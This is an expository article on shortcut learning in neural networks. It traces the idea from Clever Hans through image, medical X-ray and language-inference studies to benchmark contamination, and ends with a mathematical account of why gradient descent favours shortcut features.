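# Shortcut learning and benchmark optimisation as reasons neural networks fail outside their training distribution

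## What a shortcut is and why an ordinary test cannot reveal it

Shortcut learning is a common way for a machine-learning system to fail. The system gets its answers right by relying on something that merely accompanies the right answer, and it goes wrong when that thing appears without the right answer or the right answer appears without it. Neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, are prone to it, and several research communities study it under different names. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list among these names "simplicity bias" and "the Clever Hans effect", which is named after a horse.

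Mr. von Osten of Berlin taught his horse Hans with a kindergarten counting frame. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot, and he seemed to add, spell and give the weekday of a date. Thousands of people watched him, including circus trainers, and nobody could find a signal. He also answered strangers when his owner was away. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men found no trick. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then began a longer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments.

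In the main control described in *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. With numerals on cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when he did not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When they repeated each sum with the result known to them, he got 29 of 31. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so the failures could not be explained by the horse being tired or upset that day.

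So Hans needed something from the person asking. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders, and Hans answered correctly in 2 of the 35 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner, compared with 89% of those where he could. (An earlier pair of blinders had been too small, and in a third of those trials nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Von Osten counted these doubtful trials as unseen, which made it look as though sight did not matter.) Pfungst found the cue by watching the questioners. They leaned forward slightly after asking, to watch Hans's foot, and he started tapping. When he reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst could then produce wrong answers at will. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

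The questioners did not know they were giving a signal. In nearly every successful performance, the questioner stood in view and knew the answer, so more performances of that kind would have taught the spectators nothing new.

### What a random test set measures

The standard test in machine learning has the same weakness. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a set of examples and computes the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong each output is. A procedure called gradient descent then changes the weights in small steps that lower the average loss.

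The examples come from somewhere: a hospital's archive, a web crawl, a script that generates sums. The *training distribution* is the process that produces them, with the frequency it gives to each kind. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write it as $P$. With $X$ for the input, $Y$ for the right answer and $\ell$ for the loss, training looks for a function $f$ that makes the expected loss small:

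$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big(\ell(f(X),Y)\big)$$

To check the result, developers use a random train/test split, which means they shuffle their examples before training and hold some back. The held-back examples are *in-distribution*, because they come from the same process, $P$, as the training examples. Examples from a systematically different process, say $Q$, are *out-of-distribution*. D'Amour and colleagues describe a good held-out score as a kind of contract. The contract covers average performance on future data from $P$, but not performance on data from $Q$.

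If an irrelevant property of the input agrees with the right answer in 98% of the examples from $P$, a rule that uses only that property will score about 98% on the held-out examples. Increasing the test set from a thousand examples to a million would measure that score more precisely, but it would not reveal that the rule relies on an irrelevant property. The same rule would score 50% on a $Q$ where there are two equally common answers and the property is unrelated to which one is right.

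The held-out set contains the 2% of exceptions, and a tester can score them separately, which D'Amour and colleagues call a stratified evaluation. But the tester must already suspect the property, and the set must contain enough exceptions. A test set of 100 would have about two. Delzer and Bender had this problem when they compared methods for repairing image classifiers. Their validation sets (held-out examples for choosing between versions of a model) had so few exceptions that the choice became unreliable. If the property matches the answer in every example, there are no exceptions to score.

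### Stars, moons and four sets of rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the subject its usual vocabulary. They treat whatever a network has learned as a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to answers, and they sort decision rules into four sets, each inside the one before:

1. all possible rules, most of them useless;
2. the rules that give the right answers on the training examples;
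3. the rules that also give the right answers on an in-distribution test;
4. the intended solution, which keeps working on out-of-distribution tests as well.

A *shortcut* is a rule in the third set that falls outside the fourth. The property it relies on is a *shortcut feature*.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller, so they contain fewer white pixels. At least three rules therefore work perfectly: go by position, count the white pixels, or go by shape. Testing the network on new pictures made in the same way cannot show which rule it learned, because all three give the same answer every time. To find out, a tester has to change how the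 pictures are made.

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Positions shuffled | Sizes shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Look the picture up in a memorised list | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by position | works | works | fails | works |
| Count white pixels | works | works | works | fails |
| Go by shape | works | works | works | works |

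Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network with three fully connected layers on the original pictures. It did very well on new pictures of the same kind. When the stars and moons appeared in other places, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to tell them apart by position.

An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that test. Shuffling the sizes would not have changed this network's score, so a tester who tried only that might have concluded that the network recognised shapes. The rule the network learned also depended on its architecture, not just the data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have used the position shortcut.

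"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" proposes not crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain its score. It adapts this rule from a principle for animal behaviour that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan set out in 1903. The rule is a sensible default, but it is not evidence that a shortcut is present. The shape rule and the shortcut both get full marks on the ordinary test, so the score alone cannot show which one a network has learned.

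### Other reasons for failing

Networks also fail on unfamiliar data for other reasons, which have different remedies. One is overfitting, where a network learns a rule that fits the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source, as with the memorised list in the table. Testing on a random split of the data reveals this failure.

A network may also lack the capacity for the intended rule. It may have too few layers, or too few steps of computation for a longer problem. One way to find out is to retrain the same network on data in which the shortcut feature predicts nothing. If it then learns the intended rule, capacity was not the obstacle. (If it still fails, the matter stays open, since there may have been too little data or too little training.)

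The correct answer to some tasks changes over time. A system that learned who holds some office will be wrong once someone else is elected, and so would a person with the same information. No rule learned from the old data would give the new answer, so it makes little sense to blame a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues similarly say that a good out-of-distribution test needs a well-defined intended solution. White noise is unlike the photographs a classifier was trained on, but it doesn't meet this requirement because it has no correct label.

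### Who decides what was intended

These definitions depend on the solution people intended, and that intention is not in the data. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. Their small network would have been a success if someone had wanted it to detect positions, and a network that sorted by shape would then have been using a shortcut.

Bell and Wang (2024) write in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the training procedure finds. They surveyed 287 papers to see what researchers object to when they call a correlation spurious. Researchers objected that the correlation does not generalise in 44% of the papers, that it is irrelevant to the task in 36%, that it does harm in 28%, and that a human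 would not use it in 18% (a paper could make several of these objections). Only 12 papers used the definition from statistics, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal.

That definition would be a poor guide here. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and bright nights, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, yet a model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness of the night. Whether relying on a correlation is a shortcut depends on whether the correlation holds where the model will be used. No function can work under every possible distribution, since some distributions break whatever correlation it relies on. Anyone who says that a model has learned a shortcut therefore needs to specify the change in distribution that the model should have handled. This is easy for addition, because everyone agrees that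 the rule should work for numbers that were not in the examples, but for photographs someone has to judge whether the test images should come from another city or another continent.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways in which data can lead a network to learn a shortcut. Sometimes a rule that uses the shortcut is the most accurate one for the data. If doctors have drawn in ink around the skin lesions they judged cancerous, the ink may carry information that is not otherwise in the picture, and the most accurate rule for those pictures has to use it. In many other cases, a large number of rules reach the same held-out score, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. They call this second case *underspecification*. In their experiments, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, could produce networks with different shortcuts.

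### Language models and benchmarks

The same vocabulary applies to language models. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". The usual loss in *next-token prediction* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "all", the loss is $-\ln 0.44$, or about 0.82; at a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.11. Training repeats this over an enormous body of text, each time starting from the correct preceding words (known as teacher forcing). To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. It answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin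 of Species*, "Charles" should be likely, and after "Charles", "Darwin".

Jurafsky and Martin list sentences from which a model might learn something in this way. A model could pick up some mathematics from a sentence stating that the square root of 4 is 2. It might also come to associate professors with men from many sentences like the one that begins "The professor said that he". In both cases, the loss goes down when the right token becomes more probable, whether the model has worked out a square root or has only seen that sentence many times.

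A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward, for instance for a correct final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits these models with particular gains in mathematics, coding and science. When the reward depends only on the final answer, earning it does not show that the steps follow a general method.

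A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. MMLU, a widely used one, consists of multiple-choice questions, such as which of four outputs a line of Python code produces. The questions matter mainly as a proxy for an ability, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that a dataset is useful only as long as it is a good proxy. In 2020 they wrote that the most popular benchmarks relied on in-distribution tests. It is now often hard to tell whether a benchmark is in-distribution for a model whose training text includes much of the web. Some of the benchmark's questions may have been in that text, which is known as *contamination*. Developers also train, tune and select models in ways that raise their scores. This is *benchmark optimisation*, and it can be unintentional.

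Two claims link shortcut learning and benchmark optimisation to the failures of real networks. The first is that training objectives reward shortcuts. In its weak form, this is close to true by definition, since any rule that lowers the loss on the training distribution counts as a success. The strong form, which only experiments can settle, is that training tends to find the shortcut even where the intended solution fits the data just as well. The second claim is that benchmark optimisation hides shortcuts or makes them worse. A benchmark hides a shortcut if it shares the shortcut feature with the training data. Benchmark optimisation makes shortcuts worse only if choosing models by their scores favours those that use shortcuts over those that have learned the intended rule. It is not obvious that it does, because models that have learned the rule also score well.

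## 2011 to 2019: image and language models that scored well on the wrong cue

During the 2010s, researchers in computer vision, medicine and language processing found systems that did well on held-out examples but badly on slightly different ones. At first they treated each failure as a separate fault in a particular dataset or kind of model.

### Photographs

In 2011, Torralba and Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a classifier to tell which of 12 object-recognition datasets a photograph came from, a task they called Name That Dataset. They used 1,000 photographs from each dataset for training. The classifier identified the source of new photographs correctly 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. On pictures cropped to show only a car, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One of those datasets had mostly side views of cars, and another had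 many racing cars.

They then trained a car classifier on each of six collections and tested each classifier on all six. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when photographs with a car rank above those without. Scores averaged 53.4% when the training and test photographs came from the same collection and 27.5% when they didn't. Some of that drop could be because the other collections were harder, so comparing different classifiers on the same test is safer. On ImageNet's test photographs, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4%, and those trained on the other collections averaged 29.4%.

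These classifiers were support vector machines, an older kind of learning program, rather than neural networks. The bias was already in the data, because the people who built each collection had favoured certain scenes and photographers tend to capture an object from the same few angles.

The background of a photograph can be the wrong cue. Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed a commercial recognition service a cow in an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence (*Recognition in Terra Incognita*, 2018). For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

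To measure the effect properly, they used camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. They trained a network on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those places and on pictures from nine new places in the same region. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar places and 41.04% at the new ones.

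A fixed camera always has the same scene behind the animal, and this background probably explains some of the extra error at new places. When Beery and her co-authors cropped the pictures to the animal, the gap halved from about 22 percentage points to 11, but the error still rose from 8.14% at familiar places to 19.56% at new ones. Lighting, camera type and the animals' distance from the lens also vary from place to place. Collecting more pictures at the same ten places wouldn't have helped much, since doubling the number of cropped training pictures only raised accuracy at new places from 83.0% to 83.4%.

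The problem is worse when a model is used in a new region, where the species may be unfamiliar too. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, suggested first finding the animal with a general detector, then classifying it with a model trained on a small set of local pictures. *WildIng* (2026) uses the 2018 pictures and others from the African savanna to test how well models handle a change of region.

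People also use context. Geirhos and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper on shortcuts that people recognise an object faster when it appears where they expect it, but that missing context affects their answers much less. Grass is useful evidence, since an animal in a pasture is more likely to be a cow, but a model that relies on it too heavily can't recognise a cow without it.

### Texture against shape

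In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested many researchers' belief that image networks recognise objects by their shapes. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 *cue-conflict* images in which shape and texture indicate different objects. One had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They used only objects and textures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly.

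People and networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The people were told that there was no right or wrong answer. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three were between 17.2% and 42.9%. (These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, of which there were many, because some of the repainted pictures were hard for everyone.)

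A cue-conflict image, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin texture, shows only which of the two cues has more influence on a model's answer. "Cat" isn't inherently the correct answer, since elephant skin is good evidence of an elephant. A preference for texture on these images therefore doesn't by itself show that texture is a shortcut.

The study's second experiment comes closer to showing that texture was a shortcut. The researchers repainted all of ImageNet, which has 1,000 image categories, in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five predictions.

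| ResNet-50 trained on | Ordinary ImageNet | Repainted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Repainted ImageNet | 82.6% | 79.0% |

The fall to 16.4% is hard to interpret because a picture in the style of a painting differs from a photograph in many ways. The bottom row is more informative because it shows that the same architecture could learn to classify the repainted pictures, and that what it learned also worked on ordinary photographs, which it had not been trained on. Its share of shape answers on the cue-conflict images rose from 22% to 81%. So the network could use shape, but ordinary ImageNet had not required it to. A modified network that could only combine evidence from 9-by-9-pixel patches, far too small to contain most outlines, still scored 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet.

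The four networks date from 2012 to 2015, and their scores depended heavily on the training pictures, so they are a poor guide to how a 2026 vision model would classify the elephant-skinned cat.

### Chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a cue that doctors would have had little reason to notice, whereas the cue in the photograph studies was visible to anyone who looked for it. They had 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

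A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). In the pooled data, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would therefore predict pneumonia well, even without looking at the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that this would give an AUC of 0.861.

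To apply that rule, a network has to identify where each X-ray was taken. The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital system, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals. But removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because the hospital could also be identified from most other parts of the image.

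This second network showed only that the information was available. To find out whether a pneumonia network would use it, Zech and colleagues varied how well the hospital predicted the disease. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both, the network had an AUC of 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those two hospitals but fell to 0.641 at Indiana.

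The rise from 0.739 to 0.899 is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a cue. The fall at Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error are wide. Networks trained on a single hospital system also did about as well at Indiana as on X-rays from their own system. Performance was significantly worse at outside hospitals in three of the study's five comparisons.

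The network trained on X-rays from both hospital systems had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone, where knowing the hospital system is no help. Geirhos and colleagues therefore went too far when they later wrote that the network had made its predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all".

The hospital where an X-ray was taken is also relevant to the diagnosis. If a third of the X-rays at a hospital show pneumonia, a doctor there has good reason to suspect it. But the information stops being useful at a hospital whose rate the network hasn't learned, and it misleads a doctor who takes the network's score as a reading of the lungs. Zech and colleagues give another example, the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, which appear in later X-rays. A network that detects tubes might score well at every hospital but would miss undiagnosed patients, who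 don't have a tube yet.

### Half of a sentence pair

The main language benchmarks of the period had a similar weakness. Many of them tested *natural language inference*, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it or leaves it open. Researchers built two large datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, by paying online workers to write one hypothesis of each kind for each premise.

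Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI. With no premise to infer from, it should have done little better than always giving the most common answer, which is right about 35% of the time.

The workers' habits left patterns that the paper calls *annotation artifacts*. Workers often contradicted a premise by negating something. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one wrote that she was not taking money for any of them. Words such as "nobody" and "never" were therefore more common in contradictions. So was "cat", probably because many of the SNLI premises described photographs of dogs. Entailed hypotheses tended to be short and to use general words like "animal" and "outdoors", both of which appeared in the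 example in the workers' instructions.

These traces were common. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a finding by Poliak and colleagues that on six of ten natural language inference datasets, models given only the hypothesis did better than always choosing the most common answer.

A classifier's success without the premise proves that a shortcut exists, but not that models given both sentences use it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test examples into those their classifier got right, which they called easy, and those it got wrong, which they called hard. The best of three full models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The easy examples raised its overall score considerably, but 72.7% is still about twice the score expected from guessing, so the model must have learned something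 about how the two sentences relate.

Some of the artifacts also reflect real inferences. A dog is an animal, so a model that learns to expect "animal" after "dog" has learned something true. Gururangan and colleagues advised against simply deleting the easy examples, both for this reason and because deletion can create a new cue. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes "no" a sign that the answer is not contradiction. They preferred to balance such words across the three answers.

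### Word overlap and HANS

They also found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI contained only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. This suggests a rule of answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test called HANS for this rule and two narrower versions of it.

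In one example, the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". The rule gives "entailment", which is correct. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the rule still gives "entailment", because the hypothesis still contains only words from the premise. This answer is wrong, because the new premise says that the judge paid the actor.

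MultiNLI's training set of 392,702 pairs had 2,158 that supported the overlap rule and only 261 that went against it. About half of those 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care", then "I care"), so a model could handle them by adding a second crude rule and keeping the first. For HANS, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs from templates, and the overlap rule gave the wrong answer for half of them.

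"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The best was BERT, a network that had first learned from a very large body of text, which scored 84.1% on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS, all four models did almost perfectly where the overlap rule gave the right answer. Where it gave the wrong answer, they mostly scored below 10%, although random guessing would have scored 50%. BERT failed on every pair that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer called the judge". But it was right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" followed by "The actor saw the doctor", so it was not applying the overlap rule to everything.

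Difficulty alone would not explain why the models were nearly perfect on one half of HANS and nearly always wrong on the other. Online workers averaged 76% on a sample of the test, well below the 92% such workers had scored on MultiNLI, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers were about equally accurate on the two halves (75% where the answer was entailment and 77% where it wasn't).

Another possibility is that the models could not represent who did what to whom. McCoy and colleagues tested this by adding 30,000 new pairs of the same types as those in HANS to the training data. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MultiNLI score barely changed (84.4%). Some of the improvement came from learning the templates. When they left certain types out of the training data, BERT handled some of the omitted types well and others not at all. It failed completely on passive sentences that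 entailed the hypothesis, probably because most of the passives still in its training data did not entail theirs.

### Arguments and the word "not"

BERT's best-known failure of this kind came on a test of argument comprehension. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two *warrants*, unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. The model has to pick the one that supports the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

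*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced the test and concluded that looking at words or phrases would not be enough to solve it. The paper's own neural networks had done poorly. In a competition that followed, all but one of the entries scored 60% or less. Niven and Kao reported in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019) that BERT reached 77% in the best of 20 runs, three points below the average for people without training. They distrusted the result because many of the items need knowledge about the world that the test does not supply.

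They looked for words that gave the answer away. Suppose a word $k$ appears in only one of the two warrants in $\alpha_k$ of the $n$ items, and that in $c_k$ of those it is in the correct one. They defined the word's productivity and coverage as

$$\pi_k = \frac{c_k}{\alpha_k}, \qquad \xi_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{n}$$

The strongest single-word cue was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61% over the whole dataset. Choosing the warrant with "not" when only one contained it, and guessing at random otherwise, would give an accuracy of about 57% ($0.64 \times 0.61 + 0.36 \times 0.5$). In the test set, the word's productivity was only 52%, so the same strategy would score just over 51%. BERT must have combined many weaker cues, since it reached 71% in its best run when given only the warrants, without the claim or reason.

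Niven and Kao explained the remaining six points by testing other partial inputs. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim raised it by two. This explanation is weak because it uses only the best runs. In the median run, adding the reason lowered BERT's score from 67.5% to 57.4%.

Their other test is much more convincing. For each item, they added a second version that negated the claim but kept the reason and both warrants. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, for example, the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is right in one version and wrong in the other, so a model that ignores the claim will choose the same warrant both times and score exactly 50%. BERT's best score on the balanced set was 53%, and its median was 50%.

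Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That is fair as a description of what it learned from this dataset, which had only 1,210 training items, but it doesn't show that a network like BERT could never learn the task. Their analysis also helps explain why the 2017 researchers were mistaken. The weaker models relied more on "not", whereas BERT had learned when to ignore it and use other cues. A weak model's failure is therefore poor evidence that a dataset has no shortcuts, since a stronger model may find them.

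### One method and one problem

In several of these experiments, the researchers suspected that a model was relying on a cue, built examples in which the cue and the correct answer disagreed, and compared the scores. Pfungst had tested von Osten's horse the same way.

The score of a model that follows a cue depends on how the test examples are built. If the cue always points to the wrong answer, as in half of HANS, the model will score close to 0%. If the cue is right half the time, as in the balanced argument test, the model will score 50%, the same as if it were guessing. Scores near zero are better evidence that a model is following a cue, because it needs a consistent wrong rule to get nearly everything wrong. Averaging can hide these scores, since a model that gets one half of HANS right and the other half wrong scores 50% overall, which looks like guessing.

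In 2018 and 2019, researchers were pointing out parallels between the failures of image and language models. Gururangan and colleagues compared the artifacts they had found with the biases that other teams had found in questions about pictures. McCoy and colleagues cited an image network that labelled a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars had appeared with people in its training pictures. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues described failures such as the cow on the beach, the pneumonia network and the argument test as symptoms of one underlying problem, shortcut learning.

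The cues came from quite different sources, such as photographers' habits, paid writers' haste and the kinds of patient a hospital admits. Any common cause must lie in how networks come to rely on some cues over others, and most experiments on that came after 2018.

### Later models

BERT still fails in the same way when it is trained on MultiNLI. In *UNMASK* (2026), it scored 84.6% on that benchmark and 52.4% on HANS overall, but only 9.5% on the word-overlap pairs where the rule is wrong. This result doesn't apply to current chatbots, which aren't trained on MultiNLI alone. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) also uses HANS to test Llama 2, a language model from 2023, after further training on MultiNLI.

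There is some evidence that word overlap affects larger models too. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to write out its reasoning, tended to be less accurate on inference datasets where the two sentences shared fewer words. This is only a correlation. The sentences with less overlap also tended to be longer, and they may have been harder for reasons unrelated to any shortcut.

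Scores on the harder inference benchmarks have risen. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), researchers collected examples designed to defeat the models of the time. When trained on the benchmark's examples, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored about 43% on the second and third rounds, and a version given only the hypothesis scored about 42%. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), the reasoning model Grok 4.7 averages 77.9% over all three rounds, on a sample of 400 items per task.

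The same study varies the partial-input experiment by deleting all the nouns or all the verbs. On MultiNLI, GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance without the nouns and 71% without the verbs. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 43% and 60%. These results are suggestive but harder to interpret than those of 2018, because two sentences without their verbs may still hold enough for a careful reader to work out the answer, while a hypothesis without its premise gives a model nothing to infer from. The results also depend heavily on the scoring. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% of its performance by the study's preferred measure and 22% by plain accuracy.

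## 2018 to 2022: why training picks the easier cue, and what the repairs achieved

Gradient descent can produce a network that relies on a shortcut feature even when another property of the input would give the right answer every time. A model with two weights is enough to show how.

### A model with two weights

Suppose the right answer $y$ is either $1$ or $-1$, and each input has two numerical features. The *core feature*, which the designers want the model to use, equals $y$. The shortcut feature equals $3y$. The model multiplies the core feature by a weight $w_c$ and the shortcut feature by a weight $w_s$, then adds the results to get a score. It answers $1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Either feature alone would be enough to answer every input correctly.

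Logistic regression trains this model with the loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. Here $m$ is the margin, the score multiplied by $y$, which is positive when the answer is right and grows as the model becomes more confident. In this example $m = w_c + 3w_s$. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to how quickly the loss falls as that weight rises:

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_c} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_s} = \frac{3}{1+e^{m}}$$

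Both weights start at zero, and the shortcut weight always grows three times as fast as the core weight. When the core weight reaches 1, the shortcut weight is 3, and an input with $y=1$ gets a score of $1 + 9 = 10$, 90% of which comes from the shortcut. If the shortcut feature reverses, so that it equals $-3y$, the score becomes $1 - 9 = -8$ and every answer is wrong. Training for longer makes both weights larger but doesn't change their ratio.

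The two features are equally accurate and equally simple. The model relies on the shortcut because the shortcut's values are larger. In a two-weight model, a programmer could correct this by rescaling the inputs, but in a deep network the features are patterns spread over many internal numbers, and nobody knows in advance which ones to shrink.

Real datasets usually contain some exceptions. Suppose the shortcut feature has the wrong sign in 5% of the training examples. At zero weights every example has a margin of 0, so the average push on the core weight is $\tfrac12$. The push on the shortcut weight is

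$$\tfrac12\,(0.95 \times 3 - 0.05 \times 3) = 1.35,$$

which is still 2.7 times as large. After one step, the model gets all the exceptions wrong, because their margins are proportional to $1 - 3 \times 2.7 = -7.1$.

Later in training, the exceptions have more influence because their loss is still high, while the other examples have large margins and barely affect the weights. The two groups' opposing effects on the shortcut weight balance when $0.95\,e^{-3w_s} = 0.05\,e^{3w_s}$, so it settles near $\ln(19)/6$, or about 0.49. The core weight keeps growing, and when it passes $3 \times 0.49 = 1.47$, the model gets the exceptions right. It would then also be right if the shortcut were reversed in every example.

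With unlimited training, the shortcut's share of the score goes to zero. The model approaches the *maximum-margin solution*, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Here those weights are $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$. But the core weight grows only with the logarithm of the training time, so this happens very slowly.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed a general form of this model, with a shortcut feature of size $B$ that agrees with the answer in a fraction $p$ of the examples. The first update to the shortcut weight is proportional to $(2p-1)B$. They proved that the shortcut's influence fades more slowly the closer $p$ is to 1.

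### Why a large network can keep the shortcut

Large networks often keep the shortcut even after long training, when the exceptions should have cancelled it. Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the reason in the variation among real objects, whose shapes differ and are sometimes much harder to classify. The two-weight model leaves this out because its core feature is a single number that separates all the examples equally well.

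Nagarajan and colleagues measured this on images of handwritten digits, using a linear classifier with enough random features to fit every training example. The more images it had to separate, the larger its weights had to be. They suspect this is because a larger sample includes more hard cases, but they did not explain it further. Separating every example by shape therefore takes larger weights than using the shortcut for most examples and fitting the few exceptions separately. The maximum-margin solution is the one with the smallest weights, so it keeps the shortcut. They call this difference in the size of the weights a *geometric skew*.

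Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to separate the exceptions by the core features, divided by the size needed to separate all the examples that way. For a shortcut feature that takes the values 1 and −1, they proved that the shortcut weight satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the shortcut weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers a margin of 1 by at least 1.2, which makes the answer wrong. If $r$ is 1, there is no skew and the shortcut weight can't be above zero.

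The proof covers linear classifiers, but large networks behave as it would suggest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds were on water and most landbirds on land. About 5% of the 4,795 training pictures were exceptions, including 56 waterbirds on land. A ResNet-50 learned to classify every training picture correctly, but it did not learn a rule that worked for new exceptions. On new pictures it scored 97.3% on average, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

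Nagarajan and colleagues also showed that the early push affects neural networks. They started with a set of images in which a shortcut feature matched the label half the time, then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new cases to separate, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same, but the networks relied on the shortcut more than networks trained on the balanced set.

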